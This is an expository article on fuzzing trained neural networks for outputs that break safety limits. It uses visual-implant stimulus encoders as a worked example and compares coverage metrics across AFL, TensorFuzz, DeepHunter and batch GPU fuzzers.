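# Fuzzing trained neural networks for unsafe outputs, and output coverage compared with neuron coverage

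## Fuzzing, coverage and trained networks

Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a tool runs a program on many automatically altered inputs and checks the result of each run. The name comes from a 1988 class project at the University of Wisconsin, where Barton Miller's group fed random characters to standard UNIX utilities and crashed between a quarter and a third of them. Since about 2017, researchers have also fuzzed trained neural networks, including some that steer cars or set the electrical pulses of medical implants. Testers of such networks want to know whether any input produces an output beyond a safety limit. The method has to be adapted for this because fuzzers for ordinary software detect failures through crashes and track progress by which parts of the code have run, while a network rarely crashes and runs the same code on nearly every input.

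### Fuzzing ordinary software

The Wisconsin version generated random input, ran the program and recorded a failure if the program crashed or hung. Testers call the rule that separates failure from success an oracle. This one didn't require knowing the right output, because no utility should crash on any input. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used the same oracle in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, fuzzing ten Linux utilities that AI agents had written from the documentation, alongside the human-written originals. The AI-written versions were typically at least as reliable, with fewer memory errors but more infinite loops.

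A picture viewer rejects purely random bytes at its first format check, so the test never reaches the rest of the program. Many fuzzers therefore start with a seed set of valid inputs and mutate them to produce new tests. They flip bits, overwrite bytes, and delete or duplicate blocks. A real picture with a few bytes changed gets much further into the program.

Mutation alone still rarely finds faults that depend on specific input values. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which describes an early system for testing neural networks, gives the example of a program whose fault appears only on the four-byte input 0xdeadbeef. A random guess hits that value about once in 4.3 billion tries. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free fuzzer released in 2013, gets around this by keeping partial successes. It adds instructions to the program under test that log each jump from one block of code to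 another. AFL then takes an input from its queue, trims it to the smallest size that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and mutates it repeatedly. Any mutated input that causes a jump not yet on record joins the queue for further mutation.

Suppose the program compares the four bytes one after another and stops at the first mismatch. A mutation that replaces one randomly chosen byte with a random value gets the first byte right about once in 1,024 tries. That input reaches the second comparison, which is new code, so AFL saves the input and mutates it further. Matching all four bytes this way takes about 4,000 tries if the fuzzer always mutates the input it saved most recently. AFL also counts how often each jump occurs, groups the counts into eight ranges from one to 128 or more, and treats a new range as new behaviour even if it has already recorded the jump.

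### Code coverage and what it predicts

AFL tracks a form of code coverage, a measure of how much of a program's code a set of tests has run. Statement coverage counts the lines run, and decision coverage counts the branches taken at each fork. Stricter forms look at the separate conditions inside a decision, and the US aviation standard DO-178B required one of these for the most critical aircraft software. Testers measure coverage because a test cannot expose a fault in code that it never runs.

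More coverage does not necessarily make a better set of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined this in five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew random subsets of each program's own tests, in sizes of 3, 10, 30 and so on up to 3,000, with a thousand suites per size and 31,000 in all. They used a tool to plant thousands of small faults in each program, such as a reversed branch condition or a deleted call, and counted the share that each suite exposed. (These faulty programs are called mutants, but they are unrelated to mutated inputs.) They then compared the suites' ranking by coverage with their ranking by faults found, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

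When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored suite size, coverage correlated strongly with the share of planted faults exposed, at 0.79 to 0.95 across the five programs. But larger suites cover more code and also find more faults, whether or not coverage itself matters. When they compared only suites of equal size, the correlation always fell. It dropped from 0.80–0.85 to essentially zero for Joda Time, a library for handling dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size, for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. At equal size, the correlation was typically low to moderate, and the stricter kinds of coverage did no better than counting the lines covered.

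Part of the reason is that a suite can run a line of code without checking its result. One of the five programs, the database system HSQLDB, shows this. When only the planted faults in code that a suite had run were counted, with size again ignored, the correlation was −0.35. Suites with higher coverage ran a great deal of code but caught few of the faults in it.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, raise a serious objection to the design of this study in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They argue that suite size and coverage are so closely tied that holding one fixed must weaken the correlation that remains for the other. Developers also do not write tests by drawing a fixed number at random. Rahul Gopinath's 2014 study of 250 Java projects had found that coverage was a strong predictor and that suite size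 did not help once coverage was known.

Chen and colleagues also point out that a lopsided outcome limits how high a correlation can be. In their example, 23 of 6,068 available tests could detect a particular real fault, so a random tenth of the tests caught it 91% of the time. Even a perfect relationship could not then show a correlation above 0.56. This limit applies to a yes-or-no outcome for a single fault, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes used a fraction of many faults, so it cannot be used directly to correct their figures. The objection about tying size to coverage does apply to their study, and "close to zero" probably understates how useful coverage is.

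Studies of fuzzers themselves give more support to coverage. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, 2022) ran ten fuzzers for 23 hours on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between the code a fuzzer covered and the bugs it found, though the two measures did not agree strongly on which fuzzer was best. Much of that disagreement may come from the bug counts. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) randomly split sets of test programs in half and measured how well a ranking of fuzzers on one half predicted the ranking by bugs on the other. On FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, ranking the first half by coverage gave better predictions than ranking it by bugs, since bugs are rare and their counts noisy. On Magma, a collection built around known bugs, the two rankings predicted equally well.

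Code coverage is useful for guiding a search and for roughly comparing tools, but it is a poor target in itself. Anyone who proposes a new coverage metric must also show that it helps find failures, by running equal numbers of tests with it and with rival metrics and counting the failures found with each.

### What a trained network computes

A trained network is a function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and returns another list of numbers. In between stand layers of neurons, each of them a small calculation. A neuron multiplies its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through an activation function φ:

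a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for φ replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result a is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer gives the outputs, which are scores for each category in a classifier, or physical quantities such as a steering angle in a network that controls something. Training sets the weights from data, so no programmer writes the rules that the network follows.

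Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and no added constant. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.1, and the activation is also 0.1. If the first input drops to 0.4, the sum is −0.1, so the activation is zero and the neuron contributes nothing to the layers after it. The computer does the same multiplications and addition in both cases, and only the numbers differ.

Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that a neural network in its basic form is a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by simple operations on single numbers. The underlying software does contain branches, but most of them depend on the sizes of the matrices, which the network's design fixes in advance, so different inputs run mostly the same code. Pei and colleagues measured this on fifteen networks that recognised handwritten digits or photographs, steered cars, or detected malware.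 Ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the lines of Python code in every network, and for most of the networks one input was enough. The same ten inputs pushed only between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons above the threshold that Pei and colleagues used to count a neuron as active.

A fuzzer built on AFL's rule therefore gets almost no guidance on a trained network. After the first few inputs, no mutated image reaches new code, so the seed set stops growing and the search is again unguided.

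Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers and found substitutes for code coverage that track a model's internal states, its inputs or its outputs. Input metrics describe the tests more than the model's response to them, which leaves neurons and outputs. A neuron metric can count activations in place of executed lines of code, and an output metric can count the ranges of values the tests have reached. The low neuron coverage that Pei and colleagues reported shows that neurons are harder to cover fully than lines of code. It doesn't show that activating new neurons leads a search to more failures, which needs separate evidence.

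### What counts as a failure

A crash cannot serve as the oracle either. Guo and colleagues define an inference error as a deviation between a model's output and the expected result. For a classifier, this means a misclassification, such as labeling a photograph of a car as a face. Detecting one requires a correct label, usually from a person. Labels are expensive, and sometimes even experts struggle to supply them. Pei and colleagues give the example of executable files, which a security professional can hardly judge as malicious or harmless without running them. Fuzzing makes labeling harder because it produces thousands of new inputs, and a heavy mutation may change the correct label.

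A safety violation differs from other failures in that it can be detected without knowing the correct output. Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, test stimulus encoders, networks that turn a camera image into electrical pulses for the electrodes of a visual implant. For each electrode, the network sets the frequency, duration and strength of the pulses. Duration times strength gives the charge that reaches the tissue, which must stay below a published limit. The check works on any mutated image, however strange, because it doesn't depend on what the image shows or what the patient ought to see. The same kind of check can detect a drug dose above a maximum or a current beyond what a device can deliver.

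The search for numerical errors in *TensorFuzz* also needs no labels. Odena and Goodfellow deliberately included arithmetic prone to numerical errors in a digit classifier, which they trained to 98% accuracy on held-out images. No image in the dataset triggered the fault, but their fuzzer quickly found mutated images on which the calculation returned "not a number", a result that is wrong whatever digit the image shows.

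Neither kind of failure implies the other. An encoder can generate pulses that would produce the intended picture but exceed the charge limit; the encoders in *Fuzzing the brain* were trained for fidelity, with no explicit safety limits. Conversely, Pei and colleagues found a driving network that correctly turned left on one road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. A limit on the steering angle would not catch this error, because a right turn of the same size is acceptable on another road. They detected it by looking for disagreement among several networks trained for the same task. Checks on outputs are easy to run because they cover only the harms that someone can write down as a limit.

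### Black-box and white-box access

A tester's access to the model limits which metrics they can use. With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them read the weights, every neuron's activation and usually the gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the activations. (Writers on AI also call networks black boxes because their decisions are hard to explain. In that sense, a network may still be a black box to a tester with white-box access.) AFL's users call it grey-box because it falls between the two: it reads a trace of the running program but doesn't analyse the code.

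A network's developer normally has white-box access, which is often unavailable to outsiders such as a hospital that buys a sealed device, a regulator whose applicant keeps the weights secret, or a customer who reaches the model through a remote service. These testers cannot compute neuron metrics, so they must rely on output metrics. Downing and colleagues designed their method with proprietary and closed-source encoders in mind, and it uses neither weights nor gradients. Developers can use either kind of metric, but it is an open question whether using neuron metrics exposes enough extra violations to justify the effort.

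The tester first writes the safety limits as inequalities that every output must satisfy. A program then mutates inputs from a seed set, runs the network on each result and records every violation. A coverage metric, on neurons or on outputs, can decide which mutated inputs join the seed set. Without a metric, the tester adds all of them or none. Finally, the tester must judge whether fuzzing with the metric found more violations, or more varied ones, than a random baseline with the same number of tests, and what they can conclude about the network from the violations found, or from finding none.

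## Writing safety limits as checks on outputs

A fuzzer can check a safety limit only if someone has written it as a pass-or-fail calculation on the network's outputs. For example, "the implant must not damage the retina" has to be replaced by a limit such as "pulse duration times current must not exceed 0.628 microcoulombs on any electrode", and someone still has to justify the number. The stimulus encoders in *Fuzzing the brain* are a good example because their outputs are physical quantities for which clinicians and regulators had already set limits.

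### The encoders and their four limits

A visual implant produces spots of light, called phosphenes, by passing current through electrodes on the retina or in the visual part of the brain. Researchers train a stimulus encoder using a simulation that predicts what a patient would see from each pattern of pulses. The training favours patterns whose predicted picture resembles the camera image.

The retinal encoder that Downing and colleagues tested takes a grayscale image and returns a frequency, a duration and an amplitude (the strength of the current) for each electrode in a 15-by-15 grid, for a total of 675 outputs per image. The cortical encoder drives 60 electrodes in the primary visual cortex and returns only an amplitude for each, because its designers fixed the frequency and duration in advance.

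Every pulse has two phases. Current flows one way for the stated duration and then the other way for the same time, so that the charges balance. Let f be the frequency in hertz, p the duration of one phase in milliseconds and a the amplitude in microamperes. Downing and colleagues write each limit as a quantity V that must not exceed zero, where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the maximum charge, current and number of active electrodes.

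| Limit | Formula | Retinal maximum | Cortical maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse fits its period | V = 2p − 1000/f | depends on f | always met |
| Charge per electrode | V = p × a − ε₁ | 0.628 µC | 20.4 nC |
| Total current | V = (sum of all a) − ε₂ | 6 mA | 3.6 mA |
| Active electrodes | V = (number with a > 0) − ε₃ | 100 of 225 | 30 of 60 |

The period limit is physical, because at f pulses per second a new pulse starts every 1000/f milliseconds, and both phases of the previous pulse must finish before then. The charge limit guards against chemical damage where the electrode touches the tissue. The limit on total current protects the hardware and stops current from spreading to unintended areas. The limit on active electrodes reduces interference between them and saves power.

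The period and charge limits apply to each electrode, and the other two limits apply to the whole output. A retinal output therefore has to satisfy 452 inequalities, two for each of the 225 electrodes and two for the array. An output that breaks any one of them is a violation.

### One pulse, worked through

Suppose the retinal encoder sets an electrode to 200 Hz, 0.45 ms per phase and 1,500 µA. A new pulse starts every 5 ms and its two phases take 0.9 ms, so the pulse fits. Its charge is 0.45 × 1,500 = 675 nC, or 0.675 µC, which is 0.047 µC over the limit. If five electrodes fire like this together, they draw 7.5 mA, which is 1.5 mA over the limit.

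An excess in microcoulombs cannot be compared directly with an excess in milliamperes. Dividing each quantity by its limit gives the violation proportion, which has no units. This proportion is 0.675/0.628, or about 1.075, for the charge and 7.5/6 = 1.25 for the current, so the current exceeds its limit by a larger percentage.

Now reduce all five electrodes to 1,300 µA. Each carries 0.585 µC, a proportion of 0.93, so every electrode passes on its own. Together they still draw 6.5 mA, a proportion of 1.08. A program that checked only one electrode at a time would pass this output. (The sum assumes that all the electrodes peak at the same instant. If their frequencies differ, many pulses will miss each other, so this check errs on the side of caution.)

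A yes-or-no verdict treats a proportion of 1.01 the same as one of 3. Downing and colleagues also sort violations into three bands: marginal (up to 5% over the limit), moderate (up to 30%) and catastrophic (above 30%). Both violations in the first version of the example are moderate. The bands are only illustrative, since nobody knows where clinically dangerous levels begin, but they show differences that a count of violations would hide. The cortical encoder has a built-in charge cap of 21.76 nC, so its charge can exceed the limit by at most about 7%, while its total current can exceed its limit by more. Proportions also distinguish a safe output at 0.99 from one at 0.2, which is why some output coverage metrics sort proportions into bins.

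A patient might never receive the pulse in this example, because implants usually have firmware or hardware that clips, rescales or drops unsafe pulses. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Argus II retinal implant in 2013, and the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit* says that the implant's processing unit checks the overall current and the maximum charge per phase before it transmits anything to the eye. But a safeguard that scales 7.5 mA down to 6 mA also alters the picture, and the developer may never learn that the encoder produced an unsafe pulse. Downing and colleagues therefore check the encoder's output before any safeguard acts on it.

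### Mistakes in the check itself

Even formulas this short leave room for error. With exactly 30 active cortical electrodes, V is zero and the output passes. But Downing and colleagues count a value of exactly 1 as a violation when they define violation proportions for their coverage metric. The difference hardly matters for charge, which almost never lands exactly on its limit, but it can easily matter for the number of electrodes, which is always a whole number.

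The formulas also assume that amplitudes are never negative. An output of −2,000 µA would give a negative charge, pass the charge limit and lower the total current. If the network's last layer can produce negative values, the tester needs another inequality to catch them. "Not a number", the faulty result that Odena and Goodfellow's fuzzer searched for, causes a similar problem. Computers evaluate any ordering comparison with it as false, so a program that reports a violation when V > 0 will pass it as safe. A program that reports a violation unless V ≤ 0 will catch it.

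Mismatched units can also make the check wrong. Multiplying milliseconds by microamperes gives nanocoulombs, but the retinal limit is in microcoulombs. A tester who forgets to convert will compare 675 with 0.628 and flag almost every pulse. Trying the check on a few outputs worked out by hand, on both sides of each limit, can catch such errors before it is run on thousands of images.

### Which inputs count

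A specification also has to state which inputs its output limits apply to. The encoders' limits apply to every image, but other networks need different limits for different inputs.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Its neural-network version takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak or strong turns to either side, and advises the action with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues published ten safety properties for these networks in 2017, alongside a verification tool called Reluplex. One property applies when the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. "Clear of conflict" must then score at most 1,500.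 Another applies when a fast aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and flying towards a fast-moving own aircraft. "Clear of conflict" must then not have the lowest score, a condition that compares the scores with one another rather than with a fixed limit. The properties specify inputs as well as outputs because advice that is fine when a slow aircraft is ten miles away could be fatal when a fast one is approaching head-on.

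Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, define a specification as an input constraint paired with an output property. Their input constraint is a box, which gives every input number a lower and an upper bound:

l ≤ x ≤ u

The tester can set the input bounds one by one, as in ACAS Xu, or derive them from a radius around an original image, for example by letting each pixel become at most eight brightness levels lighter or darker. Before running a mutated input, Zhang and Sui's fuzzer moves it back within the bounds if it falls outside them, so every violation it records comes from an input within the bounds.

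VNN-LIB is a text format for writing both halves of a specification in one file. It serves verification tools, which try to prove that no input in the set breaks the limit. In version 1.0, names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. A file might contain these lines:

```
(assert (>= X0 0.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true at once. A tester must therefore write down the unsafe condition. For the head-on approach, the file would list the input ranges and then assert that "clear of conflict" scores no higher than each of the other four actions. "Satisfiable" then means that some input in those ranges causes a failure, and "unsatisfiable" means that none does. Someone who wrote the safe condition by mistake would get "satisfiable"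 for almost any network, because a single safe input is enough.

Version 2.0 allows addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it can express the charge limit. It can also express the period limit if the tester multiplies both sides by the frequency and asserts 2 × p × f > 1000. It has no operation for counting, so the limit on active electrodes is awkward to write, though a fuzzer can check it with one line of ordinary code.

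The two approaches also differ in their arithmetic. Many verification tools treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, although the deployed network rounds at every step. Version 1.0 gave users no way to specify which arithmetic they meant. Version 2.0 requires them to declare a number type, and users who choose "real" accept that rounding may make the answer wrong. A fuzzer avoids this problem by running the network itself, as long as the tester uses the same number format as the device.

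### Input sets that are too loose or too tight

Boxes suit the five inputs of ACAS Xu better than they suit photographs. If every pixel can range from black to white, the box contains every possible photograph, but almost all of its images look like static. A fuzzer may find many violations there that no patient would ever encounter, and retraining the encoder to remove them could make it perform worse on real scenes.

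Narrowing the box instead excludes realistic images. A camera on a pair of glasses tilts all the time, but a box with a radius of eight brightness levels excludes the same photograph tilted by five degrees, because tilting moves the edges and turns dark pixels light. A box wide enough to include the tilted copy also includes images in which the pixels along those edges vary independently, which no camera movement would produce.

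Downing and colleagues leave their input set implicit. It consists of whatever images the mutations, such as rotation, blur and added noise, can make from the starting images. Half of their runs for each metric began with images from the encoder's own training data and half with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also ran the retinal encoder on its 10,000 test images without any mutation. None of them produced a pulse too long for its period, but fuzzing did find such pulses, so testing on those images alone would have missed the error.

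The number of violations found is not an estimate of how often a patient would encounter them, because the total counts every violation equally, however implausible its image. A dim or blurred image is common at dusk or in the rain, but one that the fuzzer has sheared, rescaled and speckled with noise over several rounds is much less plausible. For an implant, it's probably better to start with a loose set and then sort the violations by how realistic their images are. This takes more of the developer's time, but too tight a set can leave a dangerous output undiscovered.

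### Errors in the limits

A check that works correctly can still enforce the wrong limit. Downing and colleagues took the retinal charge limit of 0.628 µC from the surgical manual for the Argus II. The device's makers derived it from the size of the electrodes and an FDA limit on charge density. Each electrode is 200 µm across, according to Retina Today (2014). Spread over a disc of that size, 0.628 µC is 2 millicoulombs per square centimetre.

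*Efficient Spatial Estimation of Perceptual Thresholds for Retinal Implants* draws on measurements in four Argus II patients that stopped at 677 µA, with pulses of 0.45 ms, because of "device safety limits". That is a charge of about 0.305 µC, roughly half the check's limit of 0.628 µC. The limits may differ because one includes both phases of the pulse and the other only one, though this is a guess. If the lower limit is the right one for a single phase, the check is about twice as lenient as it should be. A pulse of 1,000 µA and 0.45 ms would then pass at 0.72 times the check's limit when it was really at 1.48 times the correct one.

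A limit also doesn't carry over easily from one device to another. The Argus II has 60 electrodes, 55 of them enabled, while the simulated encoder drives 225. *First-in-Human Trial of a Novel Suprachoroidal Retinal Prosthesis* describes an implant placed behind the retina, with charge capped at 298 nC for electrodes 400 µm wide and 447 nC for those 600 µm wide. Both caps are below 0.628 µC (628 nC), even though these electrodes are much larger.

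The cortical limit is also open to question. Downing and colleagues describe their cortical thresholds as conservative, but 20.4 nC can't be called conservative without knowing the size of the contact. *Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation* cites a suggested safe level of only 4 nC per phase for contacts smaller than 2,000 square micrometres, and evidence that useful effects need 3 to 10 nC. In the experiments it reports, a few cells stayed active after stimulation above 16 nC had stopped, possibly because they had been overstimulated. Larger contacts spread the charge more thinly, so these figures may not apply to the array that the encoder drives.

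Part of the trouble is that the science behind such limits is thin. The most widely used formula, due to Shannon, relates the charge per phase Q to the charge density D:

log D = k − log Q

*Safety of long-term electrical peripheral nerve stimulation* gives the usual range for the constant k as 1.5 to 2.0. Since D is Q divided by the electrode's area A, the largest permitted charge is √(A × 10ᵏ). Raising k from 1.5 to 2.0 therefore raises the limit by a factor of about 1.8. *A universal model of electrochemical safety limits in vivo for electrophysiological stimulation* points out that the formula leaves out pulse width, electrode shape and contact material. *NeurostimML* describes the underlying studies as important but limited.

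Patients also differ in how they respond to the same pulse. *Factors affecting two-point discrimination in Argus II patients* reports that the median current needed to see anything was 210, 274 and 476 µA in three users, though these are thresholds for seeing, not for harm. Clinicians fit each Argus II to its user, and the FDA warns that a processing unit programmed for someone else may cause discomfort from overstimulation. Downing and colleagues allowed for sensitive patients by repeating their comparison with each limit lowered by 10%, which is a small adjustment given that the limits may be off by a factor of two.

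The four inequalities miss some harms. They restrict frequency only by requiring each pulse to fit its period. A retinal electrode could deliver 0.6 µC a thousand times a second in pulses of 0.45 ms and pass every check, although the Argus II patients in the threshold measurements received 6 or 20 pulses a second. In its non-binding *Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) Guidance for Retinal Prostheses* (2013), the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe how the maximum charge density, frequency and duration overlap on a single electrode. A tester could turn this recommendation into a fifth inequality that limits charge per second, but the right limit is unknown.

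Harm that builds up over minutes or years is harder to capture, because each check covers the output for a single image. Downing and colleagues leave heating and the long-term response of tissue to later tests with real hardware. When the FDA approved the Argus II, it stated that the long-term effects of chronic stimulation "are unknown" and might include deterioration of the retina or optic nerve.

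## Running the search

Once the tester has written the limits and collected some starting images, the search is a short loop. The version that Downing and colleagues use comes down to this:

```
coverage = measure(seeds)
while tests < budget:
    seed = choose(seeds)
    repeat 10 times:
        image = mutate(seed)
        output = model(image)
        tests = tests + 1
        if output breaks any limit:
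            record image and output as a violation
        if image would raise coverage:
            add image to seeds
            update coverage
```

The last two checks are independent, so coverage affects where the search goes next but not which violations are recorded. Suppose the metric divides the total current, as a proportion of its limit, into ranges 0.1 wide, and the only seed is a photograph that gives 0.62. A slightly rotated copy gives 0.66, which is in the same range, so the fuzzer discards it. A brighter copy gives 0.85, which is in a new range, so the fuzzer keeps it as a seed. A later mutation of that copy reaches 1.04, a violation in a new range, so the fuzzer records it and also keeps it as a seed. If another mutation reaches 1.07, the fuzzer records the violation but doesn't keep the image, because it already has a seed between 1.0 and 1.1.

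Downing and colleagues make ten mutants each time they choose a seed, to explore it reasonably well without letting descendants of the first few seeds fill the seed set. Their printed pseudocode counts the starting images towards the budget but never checks them against the limits. A tester should check them, since an ordinary photograph that breaks a limit is more worrying than a distorted one.

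Starting the search from training images tests the network on inputs similar to those it learned from, while starting from other photographs tests how it copes with unfamiliar scenes. Outside testers often have no training data and must use other photographs. Downing and colleagues used both kinds but averaged the results, so their comparison of metrics doesn't show which kind led to more violations. Reporting the results separately would be more informative.

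### TensorFuzz and coverage by distance

When Odena and Goodfellow released TensorFuzz in 2018, they believed it was the first coverage-guided fuzzer for neural networks. It treats the activations an input produces as a point and finds the nearest stored point. If the distance between them exceeds a chosen value L, the fuzzer adds the input to the seed set. Suppose it tracks two neurons, L is 0.5, and the only stored point is (0.2, 0.9). The fuzzer would drop an input with activations (0.3, 0.8), which is 0.14 away, and add one with activations (0.9, 0.1), which is 1.06 away.

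Without a minimum distance, almost every input would count as new, because activations rarely repeat exactly. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the logits (the raw scores a classifier gives each category) or the layer just before them, rather than every neuron. Coverage based only on the logits is close to an output metric.

In all ten runs on the digit classifier with deliberately unsafe arithmetic, the fuzzer found an input that produced "not a number". Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Gradients would be little help with this fault, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary output is to "not a number".

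They also looked for errors caused by quantisation, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits to reduce the computing resources it needs. They trained a digit classifier with 32-bit numbers and then cut its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer could change each pixel by at most 0.4, or 40% of the full range if pixels run from 0 to 1. For 70% of the starting images, it found a mutated copy on which the versions disagreed. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements. In a third experiment, 24 hours of fuzzing made a small language model produce six of ten forbidden words, compared with one for random search. Both methods got the model to repeat itself.

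These results show that the whole fuzzer beats plain random search, but they are weaker evidence for the distance metric. Odena and Goodfellow say only that the baseline for the first experiment sampled from the seed set. If the baseline never kept its mutated images, it couldn't build up changes over several rounds as the fuzzer could. A baseline that kept every mutated image would have separated the benefit of accumulating changes from the benefit of coverage.

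### Keeping mutated images realistic

TensorFuzz mutates images by adding random noise. DeepHunter, a fuzzer for image classifiers described in *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), makes eight kinds of change that a camera might produce. Four alter pixel values: contrast, brightness, blur and noise. The other four are affine transformations, which move the picture's contents: translation, scaling, shearing and rotation. Downing and colleagues took their mutations largely from this list.

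DeepHunter starts from images that the network classifies correctly and reports an error if a mutated copy gets a different label. This oracle needs realistic images, because the error is real only if a person would still give both images the same label. A few rotations in a row can turn a 6 into a 9, so *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xie, Chen and colleagues) allows at most one affine transformation between a starting image and any of its descendants, but any number of changes to pixel values. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that up to 98% of the mutated images kept their original meaning.

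A fuzzer can also limit how much pixels change, but a mistake in this check is easy to miss. MindArmour, a Huawei software library that cites DeepHunter, counts how many pixel values differ between a seed and its mutant. The published code accepts changes of any size if more than 2% of the values differ, but otherwise rejects any change of 51 brightness levels or more. This looks backwards, because a picture stays recognisable when a few pixels are badly altered, while large changes everywhere can destroy it.

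The oracle also determines what happens to a failing input. DeepHunter saves a misclassified image as a failed test and doesn't mutate it again, because its label is no longer a reliable reference. The implant's charge limit is the same for every image, so Downing and colleagues can keep mutating a violating image if it raises coverage, which is useful because further mutation may turn a mild violation into a severe one.

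### Choosing the next seed

TensorFuzz favours recent additions to the seed set. A seed's weight falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each unit of time since it joined. DeepHunter instead favours seeds that it has seldom used. Let g be the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen a seed, γ a constant that sets how fast its weight falls, and p the minimum weight. The original DeepHunter formula is:

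P = 1 − g/γ if g < (1 − p) × γ, and P = p otherwise

Downing and colleagues say that they adapted their formula from this one, but they print it as:

P = 1 − g/γ if g > 1 − p × γ, and P = p otherwise

The printed inequality points the other way, and the brackets are missing. With γ = 20 and p = 0.01, the two versions give these weights:

| Times already chosen | DeepHunter | As printed by Downing and colleagues |
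|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.01 | −0.25 |

In the printed formula, a fresh seed gets the minimum weight and a heavily used one gets a negative weight, which can't be a probability. Reversing the inequality alone wouldn't fix the formula, because every seed would then drop to the minimum after a single use. Downing and colleagues' December 2025 preprint contains the same formula, so the journal's typesetters didn't introduce the error.

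The surrounding text doesn't match the formula either. It describes seeds as weighted by how often they have led to new violations, but g counts how often they have been selected. Weighting by violations concentrates the search on seeds that have already succeeded, whereas DeepHunter's formula spreads it out. The experiments depended on the code rather than the printed formula, and the code may be correct, so anyone repeating the work should check the published version.

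DeepHunter's exact formula for selecting seeds may not matter much. Xie and colleagues compared selection rules on LeNet-4, a small digit classifier, over 2,000 rounds guided by neuron coverage. DeepHunter's rule found 2,096 errors, and choosing seeds uniformly at random found 2,030. The recency rule from TensorFuzz found 680, and a similar rule from DeepTest, an earlier tool for testing self-driving networks, found 677. Random testing without coverage found 390. The 3% gap between the top two rules is too small to show which is better, because the comparison gives only one total per rule on one network.

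Odena and Goodfellow, however, had found uniform selection acceptable but slower than their recency rule. The difference in the faults being sought may explain this. A numerical error may need many rounds of changes to the same image, which recency encourages, while misclassifications probably lie close to many different starting images. Uniform selection is a reasonable default for testing safety limits, where a tester wants varied violations, and it is easy to implement correctly.

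Later fuzzers added many other rules. Guo and colleagues describe some that give promising seeds more mutations and others that choose seeds by their class or by the model's confidence. *FuzzInsight* (2026) examines how starting images, selection rules and coverage criteria work together. Some of these criteria are based on how surprising an input's internal activations are.

### Testing in batches

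To speed up fuzzing, Zhang and Sui run every step on a graphics processor (GPU), including the checks on inputs and outputs. A GPU can run a network on a hundred images in nearly the same time as on one, so a fuzzer that mutates and checks one image at a time leaves most of the GPU idle. TensorFuzz ran the network on batches but did the mutation and coverage checks in slower, ordinary code.

They tested six image classifiers on more than 400 specifications. Each specification gave a starting image and a range for every pixel, and required the predicted label to stay the same throughout those ranges. They didn't run TensorFuzz, whose code has been unmaintained since 2019. They wrote that DeepHunter had no official open-source version, although Xie and colleagues had published an address for its code. They compared two batch versions of their own fuzzer with a baseline version restricted to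 one image at a time and a fixed step size. One batch version used the same step size for every pixel, and the other scaled it to each pixel's permitted range.

| Images | Fuzzer | Tests per second | Violations | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | One at a time | 79.6 | 19,229 | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Batch, same step | 407.3 | 73,316 | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Batch, scaled steps | 417.9 | 75,208 | 100% |
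| CIFAR-100 | One at a time | 15.2 | 14,562 | 57% |
| CIFAR-100 | Batch, same step | 516.4 | 60,242 | 64% |
| CIFAR-100 | Batch, scaled steps | 524.0 | 61,527 | 64% |
| TinyImageNet | One at a time | 10.9 | 16,890 | 59% |
| TinyImageNet | Batch, same step | 395.1 | 23,125 | 70% |
| TinyImageNet | Batch, scaled steps | 430.7 | 25,274 | 70% |

The batch fuzzer ran about 5 times as many tests per second as the baseline on traffic signs and up to 40 times as many on TinyImageNet. It found about four times as many violations on traffic signs and CIFAR-100, but only 1.5 times as many on TinyImageNet. The batch fuzzer had 60 seconds for each network, while the baseline had 60 seconds for each specification.

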